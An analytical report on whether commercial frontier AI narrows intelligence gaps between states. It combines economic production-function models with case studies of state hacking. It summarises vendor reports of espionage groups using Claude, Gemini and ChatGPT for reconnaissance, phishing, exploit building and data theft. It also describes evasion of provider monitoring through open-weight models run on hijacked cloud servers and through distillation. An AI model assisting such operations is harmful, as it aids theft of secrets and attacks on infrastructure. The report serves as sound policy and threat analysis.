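# Does access to frontier AI models narrow intelligence capability gaps between states?

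## The claim and the intelligence work it concerns

Intelligence is the work states do to learn other states' secrets and keep their own. In *Intelligence Trends*, the ETH Zurich researcher Renaud (2026) cites two CIA writers on what distinguishes it from ordinary research. An operations officer who wrote in 1958 as R. A. Random called it "the official, secret collection and processing of information on foreign countries" in support of foreign policy. The agency's historian Michael Warner wrote that "without secrets, it is not intelligence".

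States are very unequal at this work. The United States and China photograph the earth from their own satellites, listen to communications in much of the world and employ very large services. Most other states have only a small foreign service, a domestic security service and what allies choose to share. The intelligence capability gap between two states is the difference in their ability to learn secrets and to protect their own. A major power here is a state with global collection systems and large services, above all the United States and China, and a weaker state is one without them. Russia fits neither description well because its services are strong but sanctions restrict what it can buy.

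In the past few years, companies have begun selling AI models that translate, summarise, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Almost anyone with a payment card can buy access. This has led to the claim that a weaker state can now buy much of what a major power took decades to build, and so match its intelligence work.

The claim has three versions. The weakest is absolute gain, meaning that a small service can read, break into or hide more with AI than it could without it. That difference is the service's uplift. A stronger version is that the small service gains proportionally more than a large one, so the ratio between them shrinks. The strongest is parity, meaning that the small service can do what the large one does.

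A hypothetical example shows how much these versions differ. Suppose a major power reads the mailboxes of 1,000 foreign officials and a weaker state reads 10. After both adopt AI, the major power reads 3,000 and the weaker state reads 100. The weaker state has gained tenfold, and the ratio has fallen from 100 to 1 to 30 to 1. But the difference has grown from 990 mailboxes to 2,900, and the two states are still far from parity. If the weaker state had only doubled its reading to 20, it would have gained in absolute terms but fallen further behind in both ratio and difference.

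So a report that a weaker state did something new with AI shows only an absolute gain. Judging whether the gap narrowed also requires looking at what stronger states did with the same tool, and they are likely to gain from it too. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, forecasts that AI could let states run continuous operations against many targets at a higher tempo, and could also let less sophisticated attackers mount more operations, faster.

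### Stages and kinds of intelligence work

Textbooks commonly divide intelligence work into four stages. Collection means obtaining information. Processing makes it readable, and includes decryption, translation, transcription and sorting. Analysis means working out what the material means and how far to trust it. Delivery means getting that judgement to a minister or commander while it can still affect a decision.

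Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations that the company found and shut down among users of its Claude models, describes a small, automated version of the whole chain. Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha and including two undergraduates, ran thirteen AI agents (software in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with tools) on a schedule. The agents collected US military and government web pages, contract postings and social media material. Another program summarised this material and scored it in the style of an intelligence report, which amounts to processing and some rough analysis. Readers then received digests through a portal. All of the collected material was public, so the chain produced no intelligence by Warner's test, but it does show how little labour the later stages now need.

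Established services probably run similar chains on secret material. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's study of British law and practice, concludes that agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast stores of public and private data. The group says they probably also use it to map relationships and identify targets. It adds that almost all of this happens out of public view, which makes the stronger services in any comparison hard to observe.

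Collection comes in several kinds, and AI affects each differently. The oldest relies on human sources, people who secretly pass information to an intelligence service. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the British and Americans manuals on Soviet missiles in 1961 and 1962. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications. In 1917 British naval codebreakers read a German telegram, routed through Britain, that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

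Imagery means pictures, usually from aircraft or satellites. According to *Spy vs. AI* in Foreign Affairs, the United States built the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in the 1950s because its German photographs from the Second World War were out of date and its existing systems could no longer penetrate Soviet airspace. The U-2 later photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and analysts interpreted those photographs with the help of Penkovsky's manuals. Open sources, such as the web pages that the Changsha group harvested, are available to anyone. Hacking means breaking into computers to steal data. The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic described copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.

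All of these except open sources depend on access, meaning a position from which a secret can be obtained, such as an aircraft overhead, a cable on home soil, or a colonel with the right clearance. Hacking is unusual because the collector can create that access from a desk, by finding a flaw in a program or tricking an employee into handing over a password. This mainly requires skilled labour and software, which AI models supply. That is the main reason the evidence for the claim comes largely from hacking, and why it is risky to apply conclusions about hacking to satellites or human sources.

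### What a state can learn and what it can hide

On 23 February 2022 Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, arrived in Kyiv sure that Russia would not invade. Russian forces attacked the next morning. *Cómo las potencias medianas están replanteándose el espionaje* (2026), the Spanish version of an Economist article on how middle powers are rethinking espionage, opens with this story. French services misjudged the invasion too, and the head of French military intelligence, General Eric Vidaud, resigned. American and British officials had warned their allies, but the Germans and French distrusted the warnings and lacked the means to check them. There was a gap in what states could learn even between rich, technically advanced allies.

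The other half of the gap is how well a state can protect its own information. Japan is weak at both collecting and protecting information. Its services cannot work undercover abroad, and the law limits their pursuit of foreign spies at home. The Economist adds that Japanese agencies share intelligence in an improvised way, on paper copies. A more severe failure of protection occurred at the North African government technology authority that the Russian operation broke into, where the attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

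The two halves are linked because one state gains intelligence when another fails to protect it. A weaker state could use AI to double the intelligence it collects abroad and still end up worse off if, in the same year, a major power used AI to steal its ministries' secrets on a large scale. Evidence about a weaker state's attacks therefore covers at most half of its position, and the other half is harder to see because a state often does not know what it has lost. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that leaps in AI models are making middle powers anxious about their own cybersecurity.

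### Frontier, hosted and open-weight models

The AI models discussed here are programs that gain their abilities by training on very large amounts of data. Training sets the values of a huge number of parameters, also called weights. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Few companies can afford the enormous compute, or processing power, needed to train and run them.

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that belong to the maker or a cloud company, and customers use them over the internet through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests). The company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, refuse whole countries and close accounts. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its maker cannot see what those users do with it or cut them off, but they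 have to arrange their own computing power.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models on cloud computers that the group had broken into, which hid its requests from companies that monitor their APIs.

In the cases Anthropic describes, from December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved the company's stronger Fable or Mythos classes, through illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The documented uplift thus comes from models some way below the strongest that existed.

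Sanctions further limit which states can lawfully get access. The United States bars its companies from most trade with North Korea, Iran and Cuba, so they can lawfully sell little access to hosted models there. Western sanctions on Russia fall short of an embargo but cover its security services, its arms industry and advanced chips. China is under no embargo, but US export controls limit the AI chips it can buy, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their hosted models in mainland China. The Changsha group used Claude anyway, so restrictions on access do not always prevent it.

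### Three positions on what AI does to the gap

The best-known position is that AI levels differences in capability. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual operators. It cited campaigns that each targeted many victims at once, run by a political activist using stolen account keys, by scattered criminals and by a state espionage operator. Anthropic judged that each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. Its analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 similarly found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in their ability to organise many AI-run steps into one operation, rather than in technical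 skill.

Google's threat analysts published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) two days before Anthropic's account. Their leading case was a suspected criminal who used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Journalists made the comparison with states explicit in the headlines of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* and Otto's (2026) *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

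These findings are strong evidence about individuals compared with states, but weaker evidence about weak states compared with strong ones. A small intelligence service with a budget could presumably run the same kind of campaign as a lone activist, but it could already hire hackers or buy commercial spyware, so it may have less to gain from AI. The companies also report only the abuse they catch, so their threat reports omit major powers' lawful use of the same models, such as the use of Claude to support US military operations in Iran in early 2026. John Hultquist, the chief analyst in Google's threat group, told reporters that the working assumption is now that every threat actor uses AI in some way and benefits from it. Taken literally, that would mean they all gain in absolute terms, but the ratio between strong and weak states' capabilities could still rise, fall or stay the same.

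In September, it was also unclear how independently AI could carry out attacks. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, and that an alleged China-linked group had tried to build one with Google's Gemini model but had not succeeded. On 16 November Google published an update titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, so the September finding probably no longer holds. More autonomy supports the claim that AI narrows gaps between states, because attackers need fewer skilled people, but it also lets a large intelligence service run far more operations with its existing staff.

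There would be evidence that AI narrows the gap between states if a weaker state, after adopting AI, obtained a kind of secret that only major powers had obtained before. The weaker state's intelligence collection would also have to grow faster, in proportion, than that of the major powers. Counting attacks is not enough to establish either.

The opposing position is that AI entrenches the leading states. Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, describes an AI world with two poles, the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well the chips that train and run AI models work together. China had 15 percent, and all other countries combined had about a tenth. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to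 gain an edge in some part of the industry, or to profit by spreading AI through their economies faster than others.

Segal doubts that this will be enough if building models continues to require enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if advanced models become good enough at AI research to improve themselves rapidly. The gap between AI powers and followers could then widen, and the middle powers would never catch up. Segal also warns that, even without these conditions, the companies that own the models could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over, say, taxes or content moderation. Even the Pentagon has had a dispute with a supplier, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk after they disagreed over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

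The essay is about AI power in general, and its argument extends to intelligence only if better models yield more secrets and other states cannot get the leaders' best models. The threat reports are some evidence against the second condition, since sellers of hosted models spread them widely and the attackers did a great deal with models weaker than the best. On the first condition, Foreign Affairs assumes that being first matters, and urges the United States to be the first to benefit from AI and the first to protect itself against enemies who use it.

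A measured lag between the models that major powers use and those that weaker states can get would support the entrenchment position, provided there were also signs that the lag affects intelligence results. One such sign would be a rising flow of secrets out of weaker states. If weaker states kept pace using year-old models, the position would be hard to defend even if all of Segal's figures were correct.

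A third group doubts that AI is the deciding factor. They think the outcome depends on inputs that AI does not supply, and that the scarcest of these limits the result however plentiful the others are. A model cannot launch a satellite or install a tap on a foreign cable, and an officer still has to find, persuade and protect human sources.

Governments that want to close their own gaps seem to agree, judging by their efforts. The Economist lists a Swedish plan for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency, a Canadian debate about founding one, wider powers for Dutch and German spies, and Japan's effort to build an intelligence apparatus almost from scratch. These efforts also extend to partnerships. President Trump only briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, but according to a former American intelligence official, at least one ally is now making plans in case Washington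 stops sharing with it too.

The argument from missing inputs is convincing for satellites and human sources but much less so for hacking. One of the Changsha group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and each real one could provide access that did not exist before. However, the group limited its hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, although its target list included foreign governments.

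The best test would compare two states with the same models but very different access to intelligence sources. If the gap between their results did not narrow, or if a state adopted AI and collected barely more intelligence than before, the missing inputs would be the likely explanation. The position would be wrong if a state with few satellites, allies and human sources began to read a major power's closed networks soon after it obtained a good model. North Korea comes closest to that description, though its hackers were already very good before they had AI.

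## When a tool that both sides have narrows a gap

AI's effect on the gap depends on how it combines with what each service already has. A weaker state gains a great deal from buying cheap machine labour if that labour can replace satellites and human sources, but little if it can't.

### A calculation with three inputs

A service's output here means the useful secret information it delivers in a year. It depends on skilled labour L (hackers, linguists, analysts), access to secrets A, and AI labour T, the work AI models do in place of skilled people. Total labour is L + T. In arbitrary units, the major power starts with L = 100 and A = 100, and the weaker state with L = 10 and A = 10. Without AI, the major power's output is ten times the weaker state's under every rule used here for combining labour and access.

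If both states get the same AI, worth T = 100 to each, the weaker state's labour grows elevenfold, from 10 to 110, while the major power's only doubles. The first three rows below show the result under three rules for combining labour with access. The last two keep the square-root rule and vary how much AI each state gets.

| Rule and AI labour | Major power | Weaker state | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
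| L + T + A, T = 100 each | 300 | 120 | 2.5 to 1 | 180 |
| min(L + T, A), T = 100 each | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| √((L + T) × A), T = 100 each | 141 | 33 | 4.3 to 1 | 108 |
| Square root, weaker state has no AI | 141 | 10 | 14 to 1 | 131 |
| Square root, T = 1,000 against 10 | 332 | 14 | 23 to 1 | 318 |

Under the sum, labour and access are interchangeable. A service with few sources could make up for the shortage with more work, for instance by piecing a secret together from public records. With AI, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1, but the absolute difference stays at 180.

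Under the min rule, output depends only on the scarcer input, and neither state gains anything. A service that receives ten useful satellite pictures a day and has the staff to read them has no use for a hundred more readers. Economists call such rules weak-link models, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) notes that researchers have used them to argue that weak links limit the productivity gains from AI.

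That result also depends on labour and access starting in balance, which is doubtful for large services that collect more than they can read. If the major power had access of 300, AI would raise its output from 100 to 200 while the weaker state stayed at 10, doubling the ratio to 20 to 1. If the weaker state had its own backlog, say A = 50 because a busy cable crosses its territory, its output would rise fivefold.

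The square root lies between these extremes. Extra labour gets more out of the same access, but with diminishing returns, so doubling labour alone raises output by 41 percent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the everyday example of an AI-written newsletter that people still have to check and edit. The ratio falls to about 4.3 to 1 while the difference grows from 90 to about 108, the same pattern as in the mailbox example.

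All three rules are cases of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function used in economics, here (½(L + T)^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs substitute perfectly. As ρ approaches 0 the function becomes the square root, a case of the Cobb-Douglas form. The original Solow model of economic growth used that form, according to *AI and jobs* (2025). As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the scarcer input counts. At ρ = −1 the ratio with equal AI is 7.3 to 1.

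For intelligence, ρ seems more likely to be negative. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that when each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the economy as a whole can have a CES production function with a negative ρ. An intelligence service made up of many operations, each needing some labour and some access, may behave similarly. If both states had equal AI, the ratio would then be between 4.3 to 1 and 10 to 1.

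### Who gets how much AI labour

Assuming that both states have equal AI favors the weaker one. If sanctions or company rules cut the weaker state off completely, its output stays at 10 while the major power's rises, and the ratio widens to about 14 to 1.

In the last row, AI labour grows with compute, because a state with more chips can run more copies of a model for longer. The United States could plausibly have a hundred-to-one advantage in compute over a small country, given the shares of computing power that Segal reports. The weaker state still gains 41 percent, but the ratio reaches about 23 to 1.

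Under the square-root rule, the ratio shrinks only if the major power's lead in AI labour is smaller than its lead in skilled labour, which is ten to one here. If T is 1,000 for the major power and 100 for the other state, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Even if both states had unlimited and equal AI labour, the ratio would not fall below √10, or about 3.2 to 1, because their access would still be unequal.

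Horowitz (2018) draws much the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, based on how military technologies spread. He argues that a technology spreads quickly when there is commercial demand for it, as with railways, and slowly when only militaries want it, as with stealth aircraft. Commercial AI should therefore narrow gaps in military capability. AI that only armed forces develop, or that needs more computing power than most countries can afford, should help states that are already strong.

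The spread of commercial models since then fits his first scenario, but one of his reasons for expecting that scenario has weakened. He noted that running an algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a change in the autumn of 2024, when models began to do better by using more computing power to reason before they answer. Running them well now takes substantial compute too. The paper suggests tracking each country's "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can produce model output of a given quality, which would be a fair measure of T.

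Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that the same model is worth the same T to everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier and used carrier planes to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig likened an organisation that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

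Poor adoption can raise or lower the ratio. If the weaker state turns only a fifth of its AI into useful work, so that its T is 20, the square-root ratio is about 8 to 1. If the major power is the one that adopts AI poorly, the ratio falls to 3.3 to 1. Horowitz thinks leading militaries are prone to poor adoption because new methods threaten the people who run them. But he expects little resistance to tools such as Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, which don't affect the prestigious jobs. Much intelligence processing is similar work, so large services will probably adopt AI for it fairly easily.

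### Skills that AI labour may not replace

Adding T to L assumes that AI can do everything skilled people do, which Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) dispute in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, and judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and good judgement, much as a fall in the price of bread leads people to buy more butter. They expect machines to take over work with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. Intelligence has plentiful data but difficult judgements, so they place it among the tasks where people must guide and check the machine.

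Their argument adds judgement to the calculation as a separate input, J, that AI does not supply. If J is also 100 against 10, and output is the cube root of (L + T) × A × J, equal AI reduces the output ratio only to about 5.7 to 1. Each further input that AI cannot provide pushes the ratio back towards 10 to 1.

Part of their case has weakened since 2020, when they could treat AI as a prediction machine. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, including tasks that call for some judgement along the way. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgement and lowers the returns to others. Deciding which foreign secret would change a minister's mind still looks hard to delegate to AI, but larger intelligence services are not necessarily better at it. A state preoccupied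 with one neighbour may know better what to look for there than a major power that watches everyone.

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue most directly against the idea that followers catch up cheaply. Their *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) compares Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to copy American stealth fighters. They conclude that weapons have become so complex that the added difficulty of copying them cancels out the help followers get from globalisation and better communications. In The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* they add that engineers often leave crucial details out of their blueprints. Even the US Navy could not remake one of its own warhead materials from the 1980s, code-named Fogbank, because the people who knew how had left without writing it down. Recovering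 the method took $69 million and more than a decade.

AI has the same difficulty with intelligence tradecraft, because much of it is secret or exists only as habit and so is missing from the text that models learn from. A model can still work out some of it by trial and error. Gilli and Gilli also find that stolen designs help most when a country is "almost there" and has one hurdle left. The min rule implies the same for AI, which transforms an intelligence service that lacks only labour but does not help one that lacks access.

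Andrea and Mauro Gilli have been less accurate about cheaper technology. In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, partly because most countries lacked the communications and other support that drones require. After the fighting in Ukraine and the Red Sea, on CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz described an era of "precise mass", in which AI, fifty-year-old guidance technology and commercial manufacturing put such weapons within reach of essentially any country. The most complex systems still seem hard to imitate, but the difficulty seems to fall quickly for simpler ones. Reconnaissance satellites are hard to imitate, like stealth fighters, while hacking tools are closer to drones.

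Hacking has bottlenecks too. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, and *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) explains why few of them achieve much. Smeets lists five requirements: people, exploits (ways of using a software flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He ranks people first, including linguists, lawyers and analysts who know the target country. Infrastructure covers test networks and databases of possible targets, such as the records that Britain's signals agency GCHQ keeps of computers used by network engineers around the world.

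AI can now supply a good part of this list, including code, testing, translation and much of the routine support. It cannot readily supply years of accumulated knowledge about targets, or a person on site. Smeets notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges relied on a human source who worked for the Dutch and posed as a mechanic.

Resources don't easily explain which states got past these obstacles. According to Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts*, Smeets counts only a few states as active in cyber operations, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Iran and North Korea outperformed many richer countries before AI could do much to help, evidently because determination and organisation made up for having less money. Such states have less unfilled work for AI to do than a country whose cyber command exists mainly on paper. Newcomers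 may therefore gain more from AI, provided they have the organisation to use it.

### If AI supplies the access too

Every result so far assumes that access is fixed, which is the most disputable assumption. Hacking already turns labour into access, and if AI does this at scale, it adds to both. Suppose equal AI brings each state 100 units of new access as well as 100 of labour. The major power then has 200 of each and the weaker state 110 of each, so the ratio is about 1.8 to 1 under all three rules, including the min rule, under which AI had changed nothing when access was fixed.

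Pruet and colleagues raise a more radical possibility, that AI could infer secrets from information that nobody protects. They separate technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics, from social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. A good enough AI could rediscover a technological secret without any spying, much as academic researchers invented and published public-key cryptography after GCHQ had invented it and kept it secret for years. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI could also infer social secrets, in the extreme case by approximating a closed-door discussion from patterns in people's behaviour.

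Inference looks more useful for technological secrets than for political ones, because a state can test a rediscovered algorithm by running it, while confirming a guess about a cabinet meeting takes inside access. Germany and France doubted even their allies' warnings about Ukraine in 2022, and they could have dismissed a prediction from software at least as easily.

Hacked access is limited in a different way, because the target can use the same models to find and fix its security flaws. If good defences limit the weaker state to 20 units of new access while the major power still gains 100, the ratio is about 3.5 to 1 under the square root and 6.7 to 1 under the min rule.

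The argument also reverses if the two states have unequal AI. When AI supplies both labour and access, very little else limits output, so the gap depends almost entirely on how AI is distributed. If the major power has 1,000 units of each and the weaker state has 10 of each, the output ratio is 55 to 1 under all three rules, more than twice as wide as when access stayed fixed.

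## Hacking for intelligence by North Korea, Iran and Russia

Hacking is the one kind of intelligence collection where AI might supply access to targets as well as labour, so the claim that weaker states can catch up is most plausible here. There is also unusually good evidence, because companies that sell AI models and security software publish accounts of the hackers they catch, though they choose which cases to publish. Companies use different names for the same groups. Microsoft gives North Korean groups names ending in Sleet, Chinese groups names ending in Typhoon and Russian groups names ending in Blizzard, while Anthropic labels its cases with the letters GTG followed by a number.

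The first well-documented case of AI agents doing most of the work in a state's espionage was Chinese. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be state-sponsored, using Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and built the framework for the attacks. Anthropic estimated that the software then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

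A year later Anthropic concluded that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of the framework that the Chinese group had to build for itself. So a major power's hackers had the method first and others followed, but this doesn't establish how far behind the others were or what they did with the method.

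### What AI does at each stage of an intrusion

An intelligence service planning an intrusion first chooses a target organisation, then finds out who works there, how to contact them and which of the target's systems can be reached from the internet. Models now do much of this research. SecurityWeek reports that APT42, an Iranian group, used Google's Gemini to find email addresses and research the people behind them. According to CyberScoop, a North Korean group used Gemini to gather public information on job roles and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies, which would help anyone posing as a recruiter.

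Most operations then have to deceive someone, usually with a phishing message that tricks the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Hackers use models to write and translate these messages and to answer replies. The gain is largest for services that are short of linguists. Alexander Leslie, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, told Cybersecurity Dive that groups linked to Iran use models to keep up phishing conversations in languages their operators may not speak well. North Korean hackers need less language help when they target South Koreans, because both speak Korean.

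AI has also made fake images easier to produce. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes hackers traced to Iran who wanted fake images to use when approaching targets. They had Gemini set the camera angle, studio lighting and skin texture instead of adjusting each image by hand.

Intruders get in with a stolen login or through a flaw in the victim's software. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw and target anyone who has not yet installed the fix. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports Google's finding that hackers now run AI frameworks that monitor software updates, work out what each one repaired and build an attack on the flaw, with no person involved. John Hultquist of Google added that these attacks use no groundbreaking methods, but exploit unfixed problems much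 faster and in far greater numbers.

Once inside, an intruder has to learn an unfamiliar network, collect more passwords and gain access to an administrator's account. This used to require someone who knew the victim's software. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who often did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to Claude. One of them went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

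In the last stage, hackers extract the data and make it usable. Models write the programs that copy it in bulk, sort it and summarise it. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described most malicious use of AI as the production of text, code and media, with people deciding on objectives, targets and when to deploy. By the autumn AI was doing much more of the work, but people still directed the North Korean and Russian operations.

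### North Korea

North Korea has few satellites and hardly any allies that share intelligence, but its hackers were formidable before AI could help them. They stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The FBI also blames them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) covers North Korea's most active hacking groups. According to a summary by the security news site IntelFusions, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft placed each group at one of four stages of AI adoption. At the highest stage, a group uses AI throughout its workflow.

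| Stage | Groups | What Microsoft observed or suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Fake recruiters and front companies; a workflow for planting malicious code in private software repositories; fake identities for remote IT workers |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Fake telecom companies; mass-produced phishing files; an AI hacking agent; better malware |
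| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | |

The three groups in the top row mostly earn money. The FBI blames Jade Sleet for the Bybit theft, and the fake IT workers earn salaries. Emerald Sleet, which other firms call Kimsuky, spies on governments and foreign-policy experts and ranks lowest on the scale. Stolen cryptocurrency can pay for missiles, but it gives Pyongyang no information about what Seoul or Washington is planning. If the ranking is right, North Korea's use of AI is most advanced in the part of its hacking that matters least to the intelligence gap.

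However, Microsoft's ranking may place the spies too low, because it covers only activity Microsoft can see. Kimsuky has used AI tools on its own machines to avoid monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*.

Microsoft's most concrete evidence concerns Onyx Sleet, a group with a record of stealing military technology. Microsoft attributes more than 100 lure files (documents sent in phishing messages) from August and September 2026 to the group, which used them in high-volume phishing of South Koreans. Each file contained details specific to its target. Timestamps show that the group made dozens of files at a time within minutes, so Microsoft thinks an AI platform very likely produced them. A script filling in a template could be just as fast. The tailored details are better evidence of AI, because a person or an AI model had to write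 them. IntelFusions doesn't report how many people opened the files or what the hackers took, so the known gain is in the number of phishing attempts.

Jade Sleet's campaign in June shows a similar gain in speed. Between 8 and 12 June its members posed as recruiters for a fake blockchain intelligence company and approached people in cybersecurity, AI and blockchain. They then did the same with two more front companies, each with its own web domains, social media profiles and knowledge of its industry. The Israeli firm ClearSky had already described North Korean hackers posing as recruiters to defence companies in 2020, but now one group could build and maintain several convincing companies at once.

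Two of Microsoft's examples come closer to showing a new ability. Since April 2026, Coral Sleet has run a workflow for planting code in private repositories, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely built the workflow with an AI development platform. Sapphire Sleet probably used AI when it compromised Rust software in August, with malware that Microsoft considers much better than the group's earlier tools. AI seems to have improved the quality of both groups' work as well as its speed, although Microsoft inferred AI's role from the results.

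Adoption was also faster than Greg Schlomer of Microsoft expected. On a podcast from Microsoft (2026) in March, he contrasted Jade Sleet with the loosely run IT worker cells, which were free to try new tools. He called Jade Sleet one of the more bureaucratic organisations and thought it probably could not simply start experimenting with AI. Seven months later Microsoft ranked it at the top. Schlomer may have been wrong about the group, but if he was right, its bureaucracy delayed it by only a few months. Horowitz argues that established organisations resist new methods, but such resistance does not seem to have held back Pyongyang's hackers for long.

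Microsoft still concluded that people direct these operations and that none has become fully autonomous. The groups pursued the same goals as before, at a higher rate.

### Iran

The Iranian evidence is harder to use because much of it concerns sabotage. The best-documented group is CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies tie to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and which Recorded Future calls GreenJuliett. It attacks programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and freezers. In late 2023 it replaced the text on their screens with ideological messages.

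OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to the group in October 2024. The hackers had used ChatGPT to research default passwords for controllers and to draft scripts for communicating with the controllers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that Recorded Future later found a configuration for LiteLLM, free software that puts several AI models behind one interface, on servers that the group probably uses. The same infrastructure held chat applications for Persian speakers. Recorded Future also saw servers in the group's anonymising network communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude, but it has not confirmed any specific misuse.

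With a gateway of this kind, the organisation provides AI to its operators, where before a few used it on their own. The gateway also makes the group harder to cut off from AI, since an operator who loses access to one model can presumably switch to another without changing anything else.

On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. The attack started fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food, causing losses in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. Recorded Future thinks GreenJuliett is probably part of that unit. A broader wave of attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe followed in November.

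Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reports that Recorded Future has not determined whether AI played a role in either wave. The firm considers the group or an affiliate likely to be behind both waves, but it has not independently connected the group's servers to them. But an Israeli incident responder had the impression that AI was helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly.

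There is better evidence that AI could have helped. The industrial security company Claroty recently used AI to repeat six months of its own manual research on refrigeration equipment from Danfoss, one of the makes the attackers hit. This took 28 minutes and cost roughly $6. If one person did the original work full time, it took around 1,000 hours, so the work with AI was about 2,000 times faster.

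Claroty's experiment was easier than an attacker's task in one respect, because the company already knew what there was to find and could recognise a correct answer. But even if the true saving were a hundred times smaller, a shortage of industrial specialists would no longer hold back a small intelligence service much. The manufacturer, the supermarkets and every other state's hackers can buy the same knowledge for the same $6. The lack of this knowledge had mostly kept out weaker attackers, so removing that barrier is probably the largest real levelling effect in the Iranian case.

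Other evidence suggests that expertise was never the main obstacle. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes the group's attacks on controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the hackers spent 18 months building up and rotating a fleet of rented servers loaded with ordinary commercial engineering software. They needed no custom malware, and their connections could pass for an engineer's normal work. Once connected, they could rewrite the instructions that run a plant and falsify what its operators see.

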